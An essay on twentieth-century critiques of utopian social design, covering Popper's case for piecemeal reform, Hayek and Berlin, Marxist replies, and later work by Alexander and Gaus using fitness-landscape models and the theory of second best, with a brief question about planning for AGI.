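# Critiques of Utopian Design: Popper, Berlin, Hayek and Their Successors

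## What the critics meant by utopian design

A utopia is an imagined society in which everything, or nearly everything, is as it ought to be. Thomas More coined the word in 1516 as the name of the island in his book *Utopia*, from the Greek for "no place", with a pun on "good place". Plato had described such a society in the *Republic* nearly nineteen centuries earlier, and objections to such descriptions are almost as old. Aristotle spends much of the second book of the *Politics* criticizing Plato's city. The objections that still shape the discussion date mostly from the 1940s and 1950s and come chiefly from the philosopher Karl Popper, the economist Friedrich Hayek and the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin. All three had seen governments try to remake whole societies by design, and they concluded that the attempt itself was a mistake, whoever made it.

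### Popper's definition

The clearest account of what the critics opposed is in Popper's *Utopia and Violence* (1948), first given as an address in Brussels in June 1947. Popper set out the utopian planner's reasoning before attacking it. The planner reasons that an action is rational if it makes the best use of the available means to some end. This applies to political action too, and anyone who wants to improve the state must have as an end some idea of what the state ought to be like. The reformer therefore has to settle what the best state would be before choosing the means. Popper thought that many people accept this reasoning without seeing where it leads. He used the name Utopianism for its conclusion, that rational politics must start from a fairly detailed blueprint of the ideal state and a blueprint of the historical path to it. "Blueprint utopianism" is a more exact name because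 it distinguishes this view from everything else that people call utopian.

In an earlier lecture, *Ideal and Reality in Society*, Popper set out the planner's argument against settling for smaller aims, such as better schools. The blogger leontrolski (2022) reprints the lecture in *Karl Popper on rewrites* and dates it to 1940. The planner argues that a smaller aim is really a means, and that nobody can tell whether it leads the right way without knowing the final destination. Popper agreed in 1947 that actions need aims, but denied that the aim has to be the final state of a whole society. A government that builds hospitals to end an epidemic can judge them against that aim without any opinion about the best possible state.

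These criticisms are compatible with political ideals and with the belief that people can realize them. Popper pointed out that people had once declared it impossible to keep civil peace without tyranny, and he saw no reason why an international court and police force should not succeed too. He also wanted everybody to have a minimum income. He accepted these large ambitions because each was a direct attack on an evil that people already suffer and can describe, so they could start without first agreeing on what a wholly good society would look like.

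Utopian fiction escapes the charge as well. Someone who writes a story about a perfect island has not said that anybody should build it. Popper accepted that a reader might owe a great deal to such a vision, and denied only that the reader then has a duty to carry it out. Yet in both texts he also told people to give up dreaming about distant ideals, although in the 1940 lecture he allowed the piecemeal reformer, who mends one institution at a time, to keep a blueprint of society in mind and hope that mankind will one day reach it. These remarks are consistent only if he objected to the method of using an ideal to decide what to do next, and his scolding about dreams was rhetoric.

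A larger difference between the two texts concerns scale. In the 1940 lecture, the Utopianism Popper criticizes is the view that society needs reconstruction as a whole. Elsewhere he used "holism" for this aim of remaking all of society according to a single plan. (Philosophers also use the word for the claim that one can understand an organism or an economy only as a whole, and Popper thought the two ideas encouraged each other.) The 1947 definition rests instead on the order of reasoning, and it explicitly includes people who mean to move slowly towards their ideal. A patient legislator who changes one law a year, choosing each as a step towards an ideal society, is a utopian by the 1947 definition but hardly one by the 1940 definition. A revolutionary who tears down every institution with no idea of what comes next is the opposite case. Popper mostly wrote as if ends-first reasoning and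 wholesale change came together. They often have, but an objection to one is not automatically an objection to the other.

### The critics and their politics

Popper (1902–1994) grew up in Vienna and was briefly a Marxist, but left Marxism because he saw Marxists as dogmatic and ready to use violence. Early in 1937 he left for a lectureship in New Zealand. For years he had kept quiet about the failings of the German and Austrian socialists, for fear of weakening the opposition to Hitler. According to *The Open Society*, a chapter on Popper from UCL Press, when Hitler occupied Austria in March 1938, Popper saw no more reason to hold back and began to write. He described the resulting works, *The Poverty of Historicism* (published as journal articles in 1944 and 1945) and *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), as his war effort.

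Hayek (1899–1992) was Viennese too. He served in the Austro-Hungarian army at the end of the First World War, came home to a country whose currency was about to collapse, and took a post at the University of London in 1931. *The Road to Serfdom* appeared in 1944, when many people in Britain expected the government to keep directing the economy after the war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* describes his life's work as the study of spontaneous order, a pattern, such as a market or a language, that arises from many people's actions without anyone designing it.

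Berlin (1909–1997) saw the Russian Revolution at closer range than Popper or Hayek. He was a child in Petrograd during both revolutions of 1917, and his family reached Britain in 1921 after some harassment by the Bolsheviks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* emphasises his visit to the Soviet Union in 1945–6, when he met persecuted writers, including the poets Anna Akhmatova and Boris Pasternak. The meetings hardened his opposition to Communism and set the agenda for his later work. His lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* dates from 1958. *The Crooked Timber of Humanity*, the collection with his fullest attack on the idea of a perfect society, appeared in 1990.

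The critics held different political views, so a reader can accept their case against blueprints without supporting a small state. Popper thought the injustice of unrestrained capitalism beyond question and wanted the state to protect the economically weak from the economically strong. He grew somewhat warier of direct state action in later editions of *The Open Society*, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* records, but he kept the principle. Hayek distrusted much of what Popper recommended. He wanted a government that keeps to stable, known rules and leaves the outcomes alone, and he called social justice a mirage. But he conceded in principle some form of minimum income or safety net, which a sympathetic critic cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a "fatal ambivalence". The two men were therefore closer on income support than their reputations suggest.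 They disagreed more about the role of officials. Popper wanted officials to look for social evils and redesign institutions to remove them, which Hayek's followers tend to regard as counterproductive and a threat to liberty. Berlin was a liberal who wrote little on economic policy.

### The procedure in four steps

Blueprint utopianism, as a procedure, comes apart into four steps:

1. Choose the ideal: decide what the best society would be like.
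2. Work out the design: turn the ideal into institutions, down to who rules, who owns what and what the schools teach.
3. Rebuild society: replace the institutions that exist with the ones in the design.
4. Hold the course: keep to the same aim until the work is finished, through changes of ruler and changes of opinion.

Popper's leading example was Plato. The ideal in the *Republic* is a stable, united city in which each class keeps to its own work. Philosophers rule, with a class of soldiers under them, and the design includes censorship and useful falsehoods. To rebuild the city, the new rulers send everyone over ten into the country and bring up the children themselves. Popper thought the scheme was meant largely to keep the city from changing, because he read Plato as believing that cities decay from a perfect model and wanting to stop the decay. Classicists attacked this reading as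 unhistorical and said it missed Plato's irony. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Gorton grants that they exposed errors in Popper's scholarship. The *Republic* still illustrates utopian design well, whatever Plato meant.

Real political programmes are harder to classify. While Popper was writing his two books, he regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal, though to a modern reader the five-year plans and the campaign to produce a "New Soviet Man" look like a clear case of utopian design. The 1940 lecture even includes Russia, in a parenthesis, among the places where piecemeal reform was the only method that had ever worked. Gorton attributes Popper's view partly to his sympathy for the revolution at the time and partly to how little the outside world knew about the Soviet Union.

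Another reason to hesitate over the Soviet case is that Marx had refused to supply a blueprint. He mocked socialists who drew up plans as utopians because he held what Popper called historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which one can predict its future course. If socialism is coming anyway, nobody needs to design it. The UCL Press chapter *The Open Society* observes that when his followers took power in Russia, their literature contained no guidelines on how to proceed. They were confident of reaching socialism and began rebuilding society with very little design. Popper admitted that the alliance between historicism and utopian planning was "somewhat strange", since a consistent believer in laws of history should sit back and wait, but he still thought it was a strong one. Historicists and utopian planners both look forward to a state in which all social conflict has ended,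 and both think about society as a single whole. People who believe they know where history is going also find it hard not to try to speed it up.

### Three families of objection

Berlin attacked the choice of an ideal, Hayek attacked the attempt to design a society around it, and Popper mainly attacked the rebuilding of society and the effort to keep to the plan. This division is rough, because Popper also denied that any science could choose the ideal, and Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* is about power at least as much as knowledge. It is more useful to sort the objections by what they appeal to.

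Some of the critics' arguments concern what a planner can know. The facts a planner would need are scattered among millions of people, partly as tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot fully put into words. Planners also cannot foresee the results of remaking a whole society, because no one has the experience that would require.

Others argue that people have many genuine values, such as liberty and equality, that conflict, so no society could fully realize all of them. If so, the blueprint has no single perfect state to depict.

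The remaining objections concern power. A utopian plan takes longer to carry out than the lifetimes of the people who began it, and in that time many others will object to it or stop believing in it. Anyone determined to finish it must be able to override them, and will end up silencing the critics who could have pointed out what was going wrong.

These objections are partly independent. A planner who knew every fact about an economy would still have to choose between liberty and equality where they clash, and a population that agreed about values could still wreck its economy through ignorance. The objection from power is less independent. In Popper's version, planners resort to force because rational argument alone cannot settle disagreements about ultimate ends. Showing that it could would weaken both his case about ends and his case about violence, though the problem of silenced critics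 would remain.

The critics' targets also differ in breadth. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) counted every decision about how to use resources as planning, so he did not object to planning as such. The dispute, he wrote, is over whether one authority should plan for the whole economic system or many people should each plan for themselves. His objection therefore applies to any government that tries to run an entire economy from the centre, even one that wants only steady output and has no ideal society in view. It applies much less to a utopian who leaves prices and production alone but wants to remake religion or the family. Berlin's argument applies even to people who have no plan, if they believe that a perfect society is possible in principle. All the objections apply together only when someone holds a complete ideal, designs institutions to match it and sets about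 building them.

That description fits the people the critics had in mind in the 1940s well enough. They were officials and party leaders who had paper statistics and a police force, and who made decisions for the inhabitants of a particular country. Some people now try to plan for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. One of their concerns is lock-in, a state in which values or institutions become fixed for a very long time. Anyone who wants to avoid a bad lock-in has to think about distant outcomes early, which is the habit Popper warned against. But these planners might also have ways of gathering knowledge and keeping to a plan that no ministry had in the 1940s. How far do the objections to those state planners apply to people planning for AGI?

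## Popper's case for piecemeal reform

Popper's objection to utopian blueprints grew out of his philosophy of science. In 1934 he had argued that a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it, and that scientists make progress by finding where their theories fail. He thought governments should learn in the same way. His method, piecemeal social engineering, is to reform one institution at a time, aim at urgent evils and correct mistakes as they appear. He defended it in chapter 9 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* and in sections 20 to 24 of *The Poverty of Historicism*. He had already made much of the chapter's argument in a 1940 lecture, which leontrolski reprints.

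### Tracing a result to its cause

The core of the argument has six steps:

1. People learn what a social measure does by trying it and finding their mistakes.
2. A trial teaches them something only if they can compare the result with what they expected and trace the difference to a particular measure.
3. When a government remakes a whole society at once, nobody can trace a particular result to a particular measure.
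4. So remaking a whole society does not give anyone the knowledge needed to do it well.
5. Without that knowledge the planners will make many mistakes, and their mistakes will hurt a great many people.
6. Reformers should therefore change one institution at a time.

The knowledge Popper had in mind is modest. His examples, listed in Knowt's *Popper 1944*, study notes on these sections, are statements about what a reformer cannot do. For instance, a government cannot introduce tariffs on farm goods and lower the cost of living at the same time. In a passage that Econlib quotes, the piecemeal reformer keeps comparing expected results with actual ones and avoids any reform so complex that he cannot "disentangle causes and effects".

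Suppose a government changes the tax on farmland and the next harvest is a fifth smaller. If nothing else has changed, the tax is the only candidate cause, and the government can repeal it and see whether harvests recover. Now suppose the government introduces ten reforms in the same year, including the new tax, state purchase of grain, larger farms and a different school calendar. Any one of the ten, or any combination of them, may have reduced the harvest. That makes 1,023 possible explanations (2¹⁰ − 1), and a single bad harvest is not enough to determine which is correct.

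Even when planners make only one reform, something else, such as a drought, may have caused the result. However, statisticians routinely vary several things at once and still separate the effects, provided they have enough cases to compare. A country with 1,024 similar districts could try each combination of the ten reforms in a different district, and it would need far fewer districts if the reforms mostly worked independently of one another. A blueprint for the whole nation rules this out because every district gets the same package. Planners then can't trace effects to particular reforms, mainly because they have nothing to compare the result with. Popper's rule of changing one institution at a time is a safe way to keep a comparison, but there are others.

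Popper expected the utopian planner to object that small experiments are unrealistic, since people would learn little about socialism in a country by trying it in one village. He agreed about the village, but replied that such an experiment is still an attempt to remake a whole society, only a tiny one. The piecemeal experiments he had in mind change one thing under ordinary conditions, such as introducing a new kind of life insurance, changing the penal code or opening a shop. The planner might also point to engineers, who design entire factories on paper. Popper answered that they can do so because earlier engineers had already made the mistakes, and that even then a manufacturer builds a model of a new engine before producing it. He conceded that wholesale design works where piecemeal trials have first supplied the experience.

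Popper's argument against revolutions in the lecture is weaker. He thought that any newly built society would be full of faults that its builders would have to correct piecemeal, so their violent first step was unnecessary. This does not follow, because a revolution might remove a king who vetoes every reform, and correction might go better afterwards. Popper also assumes that small steps could have led to the same society, which is doubtful if a society can get stuck at a local optimum, an arrangement that no single small change improves.

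### Unplanned planning and missing complaints

Popper also doubted that anyone could carry out a plan for a whole society as written. The more a government changes at once, the more results it fails to foresee, and it has to deal with each of them in a hurry. Its orders to repair earlier damage have side effects of their own. The planners end up making piecemeal changes, but without the caution that would let them learn from each one. Gorton's article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Popper's name for this, "unplanned planning", and gives Soviet collective farming as an example. Output fell steeply, and the leaders improvised by killing peasants who resisted. Gorton puts the deaths from starvation and killing at some 10 million.

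Much of the trouble comes from what Popper called the human factor, the fact that people do not behave as a design requires. A piecemeal reformer can alter the institution in response, while planners committed to the whole design tend to try altering the people through schooling and propaganda. Popper thought that this leaves the plan untestable, because whenever citizens dislike the new society, the planners can say that those citizens are not yet fit for it.

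Complaints could still alert the planners, but Popper argued that even a kind dictator hears few of them because people are afraid to criticize. Rebuilding a society also disrupts many lives for years, so people will complain whether the plan is good or bad, and the dictator has to ignore most complaints to get anything finished. Officials who silence all complaints also silence the ones that report a real fault. According to Knowt, Popper suggested that political power and social knowledge may be "complementary", so that rulers gain one at the expense of the other.

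This mechanism depends more on dictatorship than on the size of the plan. A dictator who reforms one ministry a year will also hear few honest complaints. Popper allowed that a democracy defending itself against attack can take very broad measures without suppressing criticism. The point about complaints is therefore an objection to all wholesale plans only if such plans lead to dictatorship, which Popper claims as part of his argument that utopian aims end in violence.

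### Evils before goods

In *Utopia and Violence*, Popper advised piecemeal reformers to start with the most urgent evil, attack it by direct means and leave happiness to people's private efforts. He still thought happiness mattered. *Politics between philosophy and polemics* (Cornelissen, 2014) cites an unpublished paper from the mid-1940s in which Popper ranks hopes, dreams and religious ideals among the most important things in life and writes that people ruin them when they try to force them on the public.

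One reason for the rule is that evils are easier to know about than ideals. Someone who cannot afford a doctor can say what is wrong, and others can check, but nobody can report on the ideal society because nobody has lived in it. The other reason is that people agree more easily about evils, and people who agree can reform their institutions by discussion and compromise rather than by force. Popper called this ease of agreement a fact and supported it mainly with everyday experience.

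Popper's claim that people agree more readily about evils than about ideals is only partly true. Many slaveholders denied that slavery was an evil. People who agree that unemployment is bad may still disagree about how much inflation to accept in order to reduce it. Almost anyone can also reword an ideal as an evil, as when a communist describes the goal as an end to exploitation. So Popper's rule of fighting concrete evils depends heavily on the word "concrete". An evil is concrete, in the sense he needs, when the people who suffer from it can describe it without first accepting a theory of the good society. Hunger passes that test, but alienation, Marx's term for workers' estrangement from their own work, probably doesn't.

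Popper tied the rule to a moral view that philosophers now call negative utilitarianism. Its adherents want to minimize suffering and give happiness little or no weight, whereas ordinary utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering. Popper argued that a suffering person has a claim on others' help, while nobody has a similar duty to make a contented person happier. He also denied that one person's pleasure can make up for another's pain. He saw a parallel in science, where he thought researchers get further by eliminating false theories than by trying to establish true ones.

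In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart published a short objection in the journal *Mind* to the principle that a ruler's only duty is to minimize suffering. He described a ruler who controls a weapon that can kill all human beings instantly and painlessly. Some people are certain to suffer if they go on living, and killing everyone would prevent that suffering, so the principle requires the ruler to use the weapon. Smart concluded that the principle is wicked.

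The objection succeeds against anyone who holds that only reducing suffering matters, but Popper can reply that he never held this. In a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* he listed tolerance and the fight against tyranny alongside the reduction of suffering, and in *Utopia and Violence* he demanded that people have the right to arrange their own lives, a right that killing everybody would violate. He can add that his principle is about what governments should attend to first, not a complete theory of right and wrong. Destroying humanity would also conflict with his own method, because it would be the largest and least reversible social experiment possible and would leave nobody to learn from it.

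These replies are good, but each depends on something besides reducing suffering. As the Popper scholar Jeremy Shearmur had before him, Cornelissen notes a tension between Popper's negative utilitarianism and his Kantian belief that nobody may use a person merely as a means. When the two conflict, as they do in Smart's case, Popper has to put the Kantian belief first. "Evils first" is then a sensible priority for governments, and reformers can adopt it without being negative utilitarians.

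### Scale, method or aim

Popper described piecemeal reform as small, cautious and directed at evils, but many real reforms fit only part of that description. The creation of Britain's National Health Service was a very large reform. On 5 July 1948 the government took over more than 2,500 hospitals and began to offer free treatment to the whole population. But it was a reform of one institution, and Popper included health in his own list of suitable subjects for a modest blueprint. It also addressed a concrete evil, since many people had gone without treatment because they could not pay. Its size did not prevent ministers from seeing that costs were running far above the estimates, and within four years they responded by introducing charges for spectacles, dentures and prescriptions.

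The abolition of slavery is a harder case. Hardly any evil is more concrete, but slavery was the basis of the economy in the Caribbean sugar colonies and much of the American South, so ending it meant remaking whole societies. A reformer who cared only about tracing effects would have gone slowly, as Britain did. From 1834 most of the people it freed in the Caribbean had to keep working for their former owners, largely without pay, as "apprentices" for up to six years. The apprentices and campaigners in Britain protested, and the colonies gave up the scheme in 1838. The advice to change little at a time conflicts here with the advice to attack the worst evil directly, and the second is much stronger, because every year of caution was another year of forced labour. Popper would probably have agreed. Cornelissen reports that he held that the decision to oppose slavery does not depend on whether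 people are in fact born free and equal.

"Shock therapy" was the rapid switch from central planning to markets after the fall of communism. Poland freed most prices, cut subsidies and opened its trade at the start of 1990, and Russia freed most of its prices two years later. Supporters of speed argued that the reforms depended on one another. Free prices do little good, for example, if a state monopoly faces no competition from imports. Poland's economy was growing again by 1992, while Russia's shrank for most of the decade. Economists still disagree about how much of the difference came from the pace of reform rather than weak courts, the way Russia sold its state firms, or the countries' different starting points. Popper predicted this difficulty, but the reformers could answer with his own concession about engineers, since they were copying market economies that already worked. Hardly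 anyone, however, had experience of turning a planned economy into a market economy.

These cases suggest that scale is not what separates piecemeal from holistic reform, and Cornelissen reaches the same conclusion from Popper's wording. Popper wrote that the knowledge for large-scale engineering does not exist "at present", so it may exist later. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he admitted that he had put no limit on the scope of a piecemeal approach, and Knowt gives constitutional reform as an example of how far it could go. Popper then attributed the difference to the reformer's attitude. Piecemeal reformers keep an open mind about how much they will need to change, whereas holists have decided beforehand that complete reconstruction is possible and necessary.

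Cornelissen sees a difficulty in using the aim instead to separate piecemeal from utopian reform. Popper held that science can establish facts but not ends, so he cannot show scientifically that fighting evils is a better end than building an ideal society. Cornelissen concludes that Popper needed a broader idea of reason than his philosophy of science supplied. Popper's partial answer was that people can argue about ends by examining the consequences of adopting them, even if no argument proves an end correct. That is enough to support his rule about fighting evils, which he defended largely by its consequences. But the aim is still not a reliable test, because a government could fight a concrete evil as blindly as it could pursue a utopia.

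The distinction between piecemeal and utopian engineering works best as one of method. Reform is piecemeal if its proponents say in advance what would count as failure, check whether it has happened and are willing to change course. By this standard, the health service was a piecemeal reform, while a small school experiment is closer to utopian engineering if its sponsors refuse to evaluate it. Popper cared about the size of reforms because the effects of large changes are harder to identify, and about targeting concrete evils because they make failure easier to define.

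### Whether nobody can know or nobody has tried

Popper wrote that planners "cannot possess" the knowledge needed to remake a society because they have too little experience of this kind of planning. In *The Open Society as an Enemy* (2024), the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander objects that this reason does not support the conclusion. If people lack some knowledge only because they have never sought the relevant experience, they might acquire it by trying. Popper would then have shown only that utopian engineering needs several favourable conditions, including enough knowledge and a succession of capable leaders who stick to the plan, not that it is impossible.

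Alexander nevertheless thinks Popper's suspicion was correct, because people did try and failed. His main evidence is Soviet central planning. If the plan called for 1,000 coffins in a district and only 800 people died, the workshops had to make the other 200 anyway. In 1957 Khrushchev complained that sofas kept getting bigger and that chandeliers were so heavy they might pull out of the ceiling. Planners judged factories by how much raw material they used, and the easiest way to use more was to make everything larger. Alexander attributes some of the Soviet failure to the leaders' paranoia, so he does not treat all of it as evidence about planners' knowledge.

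Popper had a better defence than the sentence Alexander criticizes. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he considered the reply that planners can get the experience they lack only by experimenting on a whole society. According to Knowt, he answered that such experiments add little to knowledge, partly because nobody can trace their results to particular measures. If so, more attempts would not help much, and the word "cannot" depends more on step 3 of his argument, the claim about tracing, than on the lack of past attempts.

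But the Soviet evidence also counts against step 3 in its strict form. If people learned from the Soviet Union that detailed central planning works badly, then they can learn from a wholesale experiment. They could also identify specific causes: Khrushchev could trace the heavy chandeliers to a particular rule without any statistical comparison, because he could see how the rule gave factories a reason to make them. Popper can still defend the weaker claim that wholesale change makes learning slow, patchy and very painful for the people who live through it. That is a strong reason to prefer smaller trials where they are available. Alexander proposes a third way, in which reformers tackle a set of connected problems together without rebuilding everything.

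### Marxist replies

Marxists objected that Popper had misdescribed both their theory and the society they wanted to change. In *The Open Philosophy and the Open Society*, the British Marxist Maurice Cornforth (1968) borrowed Popper's vocabulary to call Marxism "the open philosophy" and the communist society it aims at "the open society". He held that Marxists guard against dogma by studying the actual conditions of people's material lives and what it would take to change them. If they find that poverty, unemployment and war all come from private ownership of industry, then a reformer who follows Popper's advice and fights these evils one at a time would keep finding new ones and never remove their source.

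The German-American Marxist philosopher Herbert Marcuse complained in 1959 that Popper had forced two incompatible theories together under the name of Utopianism. Popper's Plato wants to subordinate individuals to the state and then stop all change. Marx thought that the state and the nation appear to stand above individuals only because of the economic structure of class society, and that this appearance would disappear in a free society. Marcuse therefore saw Marx as an opponent of the holism that Popper attributed to him. This is a fair point about Marx's goal, but it does less to answer Popper's argument about tracing results to their causes, which applies to anyone who changes most institutions at once, whatever their goal.

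Cornforth's position is the more serious challenge, because Popper's method assumes that reformers can usefully attack evils separately. Popper could point to the results of a century of separate reforms, and he did not rule out reforms that would eventually alter the class structure. He could also ask how Marxists know that so many evils share one cause, when the ordinary way to find out is to change one thing and observe the result. But if they are right, private ownership of industry is a single institution on which nearly all the others rest, and abolishing it would both reform one institution and remake the whole of society. A government could not then use Popper's advice to change one institution at a time to decide whether to abolish it.

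## Whether small improvements can reach a good society

A reformer who makes one change at a time and learns from each, as Popper advised, can still end up in a mediocre society. Institutions depend on one another, so a reform that would help in a different society may do harm in this one. Biologists had met the same problem in evolution, and political philosophers have borrowed their picture of it, the fitness landscape.

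### Rugged landscapes

In 1932 the biologist Sewall Wright proposed treating every possible genotype of a species as a point in a space, whose height represents the organism's fitness. Natural selection then resembles a blind climb towards the nearest peak. In the political version, each point is a combination of institutions and its height is how good the society is. Two societies are neighbours if they differ in one institution. A piecemeal reformer keeps moving to a higher neighbour until there isn't one, and so stops at a local optimum.

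The number of such stopping places depends on how strongly the institutions affect one another. Stuart Kauffman, another biologist, made this precise in the NK model. The model has N parts, each with two settings, and each part's contribution to the total depends on its own setting and those of K others. If the parts are institutions and K is zero, the good or harm each one does doesn't depend on the others, so a reformer can fix them one at a time, in any order, and reach the only peak.

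As K rises, changing one institution affects the contributions of more of the others, and the number of local optima grows. When K reaches its maximum, N − 1, a single change gives every institution a new contribution, so neighbouring societies have unrelated scores. A society is a local optimum if it outscores all N of its neighbours, and the chance of that is then 1/(N + 1). Since there are 2ᴺ possible societies, the expected number of local optima is 2ᴺ/(N + 1). With twenty institutions, that is about 50,000 local optima among roughly a million societies.

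Suppose a country is considering three reforms: free prices, private ownership of firms, and courts that enforce contracts. The scores here are invented.

| Reforms adopted | Score |
|---|---|
| None (the present society) | 50 |
| Free prices | 45 |
| Private firms | 47 |
| Contract courts | 48 |
| Free prices and private firms | 43 |
| Free prices and contract courts | 44 |
| Private firms and contract courts | 46 |
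| All three | 90 |

Each reform makes things worse on its own, so a reformer who tries them one at a time and keeps whatever works will stay at a score of 50. Trying them in pairs doesn't help. Putting up with one bad year doesn't help either, because once the country has contract courts and a score of 48, the only single change that raises the score is abolishing them. The gentlest route to 90 by single steps lowers the score twice, first to 48 and then to 46.

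Popper's reformer has correctly identified the cause of each fall in the score, but the finding that free prices made things worse holds only for a society without the other two reforms. Trials in eight similar districts, one for each combination of the three reforms, would show how they work together. This method is limited to reforms that a district can adopt by itself, and a district can hardly have its own currency or trade policy.

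So far the reformer has known that the society with all three reforms would score 90, but suppose it might score 10 instead. If p is the chance of 90, the expected score of the leap is 90p + 10(1 − p), which is greater than the current 50 only if p is greater than one half. People who fear a disaster more than they want an equal gain would demand better odds. But much worse odds would be acceptable if the country could reverse the reforms. If it could discover a failure and return to 50 within a year, it would be risking 40 points for one year to gain 40 points a year for, say, twenty years. Any chance above 1 in 21 would then justify the attempt, though few wholesale reforms are that easy to undo.

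### Alexander's third way

Alexander (2024), in *We can work it out*, uses the landscape to argue that Popper offered a false choice between tackling problems one at a time and rebuilding everything. He proposes "multifaceted social engineering", in which a government picks a set of interacting problems and looks for a package that deals with them together, accepting that things may get worse for a while if the expected result is good enough. Alexander grants that Popper can be read generously as allowing a reformer to adjust several policies slightly at once, as long as the whole improves. He thinks this reformer will still usually stop at a peak far below the highest one.

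Alexander's examples are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal in the 1930s and the reforms of Clement Attlee's government in Britain after the Second World War. Both leaders had a picture of the society they wanted, but neither planned every detail, and both had enthusiastic public support. Alexander adds that people are easier to persuade of sweeping change after a crisis because they weigh its drawbacks differently. The arithmetic supports this. If a depression lowers the present score from 50 to 30 without changing the leap's prospects, the leap is worth taking when the chance of reaching 90 is above one in four.

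Popper would probably not have objected to most of either programme. Alexander quotes the modest blueprints that Popper approved of, which include health and unemployment insurance, arbitration courts and "anti-depression budgeting". The two governments did much of what is on that list. Both programmes also passed the test of method fairly well. In 1932 Roosevelt had said of any policy, "If it fails, admit it frankly and try another." When the Supreme Court struck down his system of industrial codes in 1935, the rest of the New Deal continued. British voters removed Attlee in 1951, and the Conservatives sold most of the steel industry back to private owners but kept the health service. Popper might have worried about how many industries Attlee nationalized within a few years, since that made the effects of each change harder to separate.

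Alexander anticipates the objection that a set of linked problems is just one large problem, which would make his proposal piecemeal after all. He replies that anyone who has to stretch the word "problem" that far has accepted his point. His reply is fair, but his examples don't show a government making a country worse off before making it better off. American output grew quickly from 1933 to 1937, and the British health service was popular from the start. Poland's shock therapy is a better example, since the economy shrank before it recovered. Alexander also has no rule for deciding which problems belong together. Twenty institutions form 190 possible pairs and 4,845 possible groups of four, and a government that picks the wrong group may make the country worse off without any later improvement.

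### Gaus on nearby and distant societies

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the philosopher Gerald Gaus argued that people can predict roughly how societies close to their own would work, but know very little about distant ones. Anyone who pursues an ideal will therefore often face what he called "The Choice" between taking a nearby improvement they are fairly sure of and giving it up for a step towards an ideal they may have misjudged.

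In *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems*, a reply to critics, Gaus (2018) considers a society that must organize public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. It can leave each to the market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote, which gives 81 possible societies. At present a bureaucracy provides the public goods and the market handles the rest, and a socialist scores this society at 50. The socialist's ideal, which scores 100, leaves private goods to the market and puts everything else to a vote. Putting only public goods to a vote would be a step towards the ideal, but the score would fall to 40, because incomes would still be unequal and the rich would dominate the voting. Letting a bureaucracy set incomes would raise the score to 60, but the socialist regards rule by experts as a move away from self-government and therefore from the ideal.

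The socialist can be fairly confident about the 40 and the 60 but not about the 100. Gaus expects that people who got closer to the ideal would almost certainly revise their opinion of it. He describes their position as Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, meaning that they have no sound basis for assigning probabilities. If so, the rule that the leap is worth taking when success is more likely than not is of little use, because nobody can tell how likely success is. *Political idealism leads us astray*, an essay from the Niskanen Center think tank in Washington, gives a first-hand example. Its author once used a stateless society of maximum liberty as a compass for politics, but came to regard such ideals as predictions based on guesswork.

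Gaus still sees a role for radical ideas. He compares society to a manufacturer that assigns most of its research teams to small improvements and a few to radical ideas based on little more than a hunch. The comparison is useful only up to a point, because a firm can build a dozen prototypes and scrap eleven, while a country can have only one income tax at a time.

Gaus's argument also depends on the landscape being rugged, but not too rugged. With no interdependence, there is a single peak, and every improvement leads towards the ideal. With maximum interdependence, a society's score is unrelated to its neighbours' scores, so knowledge of nearby societies would be as unreliable as knowledge of distant ones. Gaus cites the fieldwork of the political scientists Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who found that the rules making up real institutions depend strongly on one another, so that changing one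 can lead to a very different outcome. This is good evidence that K is above zero, but nobody has measured how far above.

Wiens (2017) objects that a metaphor can lead people to overlook the parts of a subject it leaves out. Someone who pictures public health as a thermostat, with vaccination rates responding to disease rates, may forget that budgets and local culture also affect who gets vaccinated. Gaus replies that the landscape stopped being a metaphor once Kauffman defined its terms mathematically, just as game theory is no longer about board games. This defends reasoning within the model, but Wiens can still ask whether a real society has anything like a fixed height. New technology alone can change how well a set of institutions works, so a peak may become lower while reformers are still working toward it.

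### Using other people's perspectives

The socialist's dilemma depends on how the socialist measures distance. If distance is the number of institutions that differ from the ideal, the society where a bureaucracy sets incomes is no further away than the present one, since each differs from the ideal in three of the four areas. Gaus points out that someone else could order the same societies so that the improvement to 60 lies on the way to the ideal, and would then have no dilemma.

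This is one of his reasons for valuing disagreement. He draws on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which people group the same options into different neighbourhoods. A group is stuck only at an option where every member is stuck. In the example of the three reforms, an economist who thinks of free prices, private firms and contract courts as a single change, "adopting a market economy", would see the society that scores 90 as one step away.

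The people whose perspectives differ most from our own might help us most, but they are also the hardest to understand or take seriously. Gaus calls this the Fundamental Diversity Dilemma. His partial solution is a chain of intermediaries. A radical atheist and an evangelical Christian may each think the other deranged, but the evangelical will talk to a Catholic scientist, who will talk to a broad-minded secular scientist, who will talk to the atheist. Ideas can pass along the chain in both directions. Gaus favours an open society, without a shared ideal, partly because it lets such networks form.

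Diversity is more useful for finding candidates than for scoring them. The economist who sees the market economy as close to the current system may know no better than anyone else whether it would score 90 or 10 in this country. Someone who has lived in a market economy might know better, but mainly from that experience rather than from sorting the options differently.

### Whether reformers need an ideal at all

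Even someone who knew the ideal for certain could not use it as a checklist. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved what they called the general theory of second best. If an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for ideal efficiency, meeting all the others is in general no longer the best option, and meeting more of them can make things worse. For example, an efficient economy has competition and makes polluters pay for the damage they do. If the government cannot tax pollution, breaking up a polluting monopoly may do harm, because the competing firms will produce and pollute more. In the table of three reforms, too, societies with two of the reforms are closer to the best society than those with one, but their average score is lower, about 44 against 47.

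The theorem is an objection to a legislator who passes one law a year, choosing each because it belongs to the ideal. Moving slowly does not prevent the harm, which comes from having part of the design without the rest. The objection does not apply to Popper's reformer, who judges each law by its results in the society as it is.

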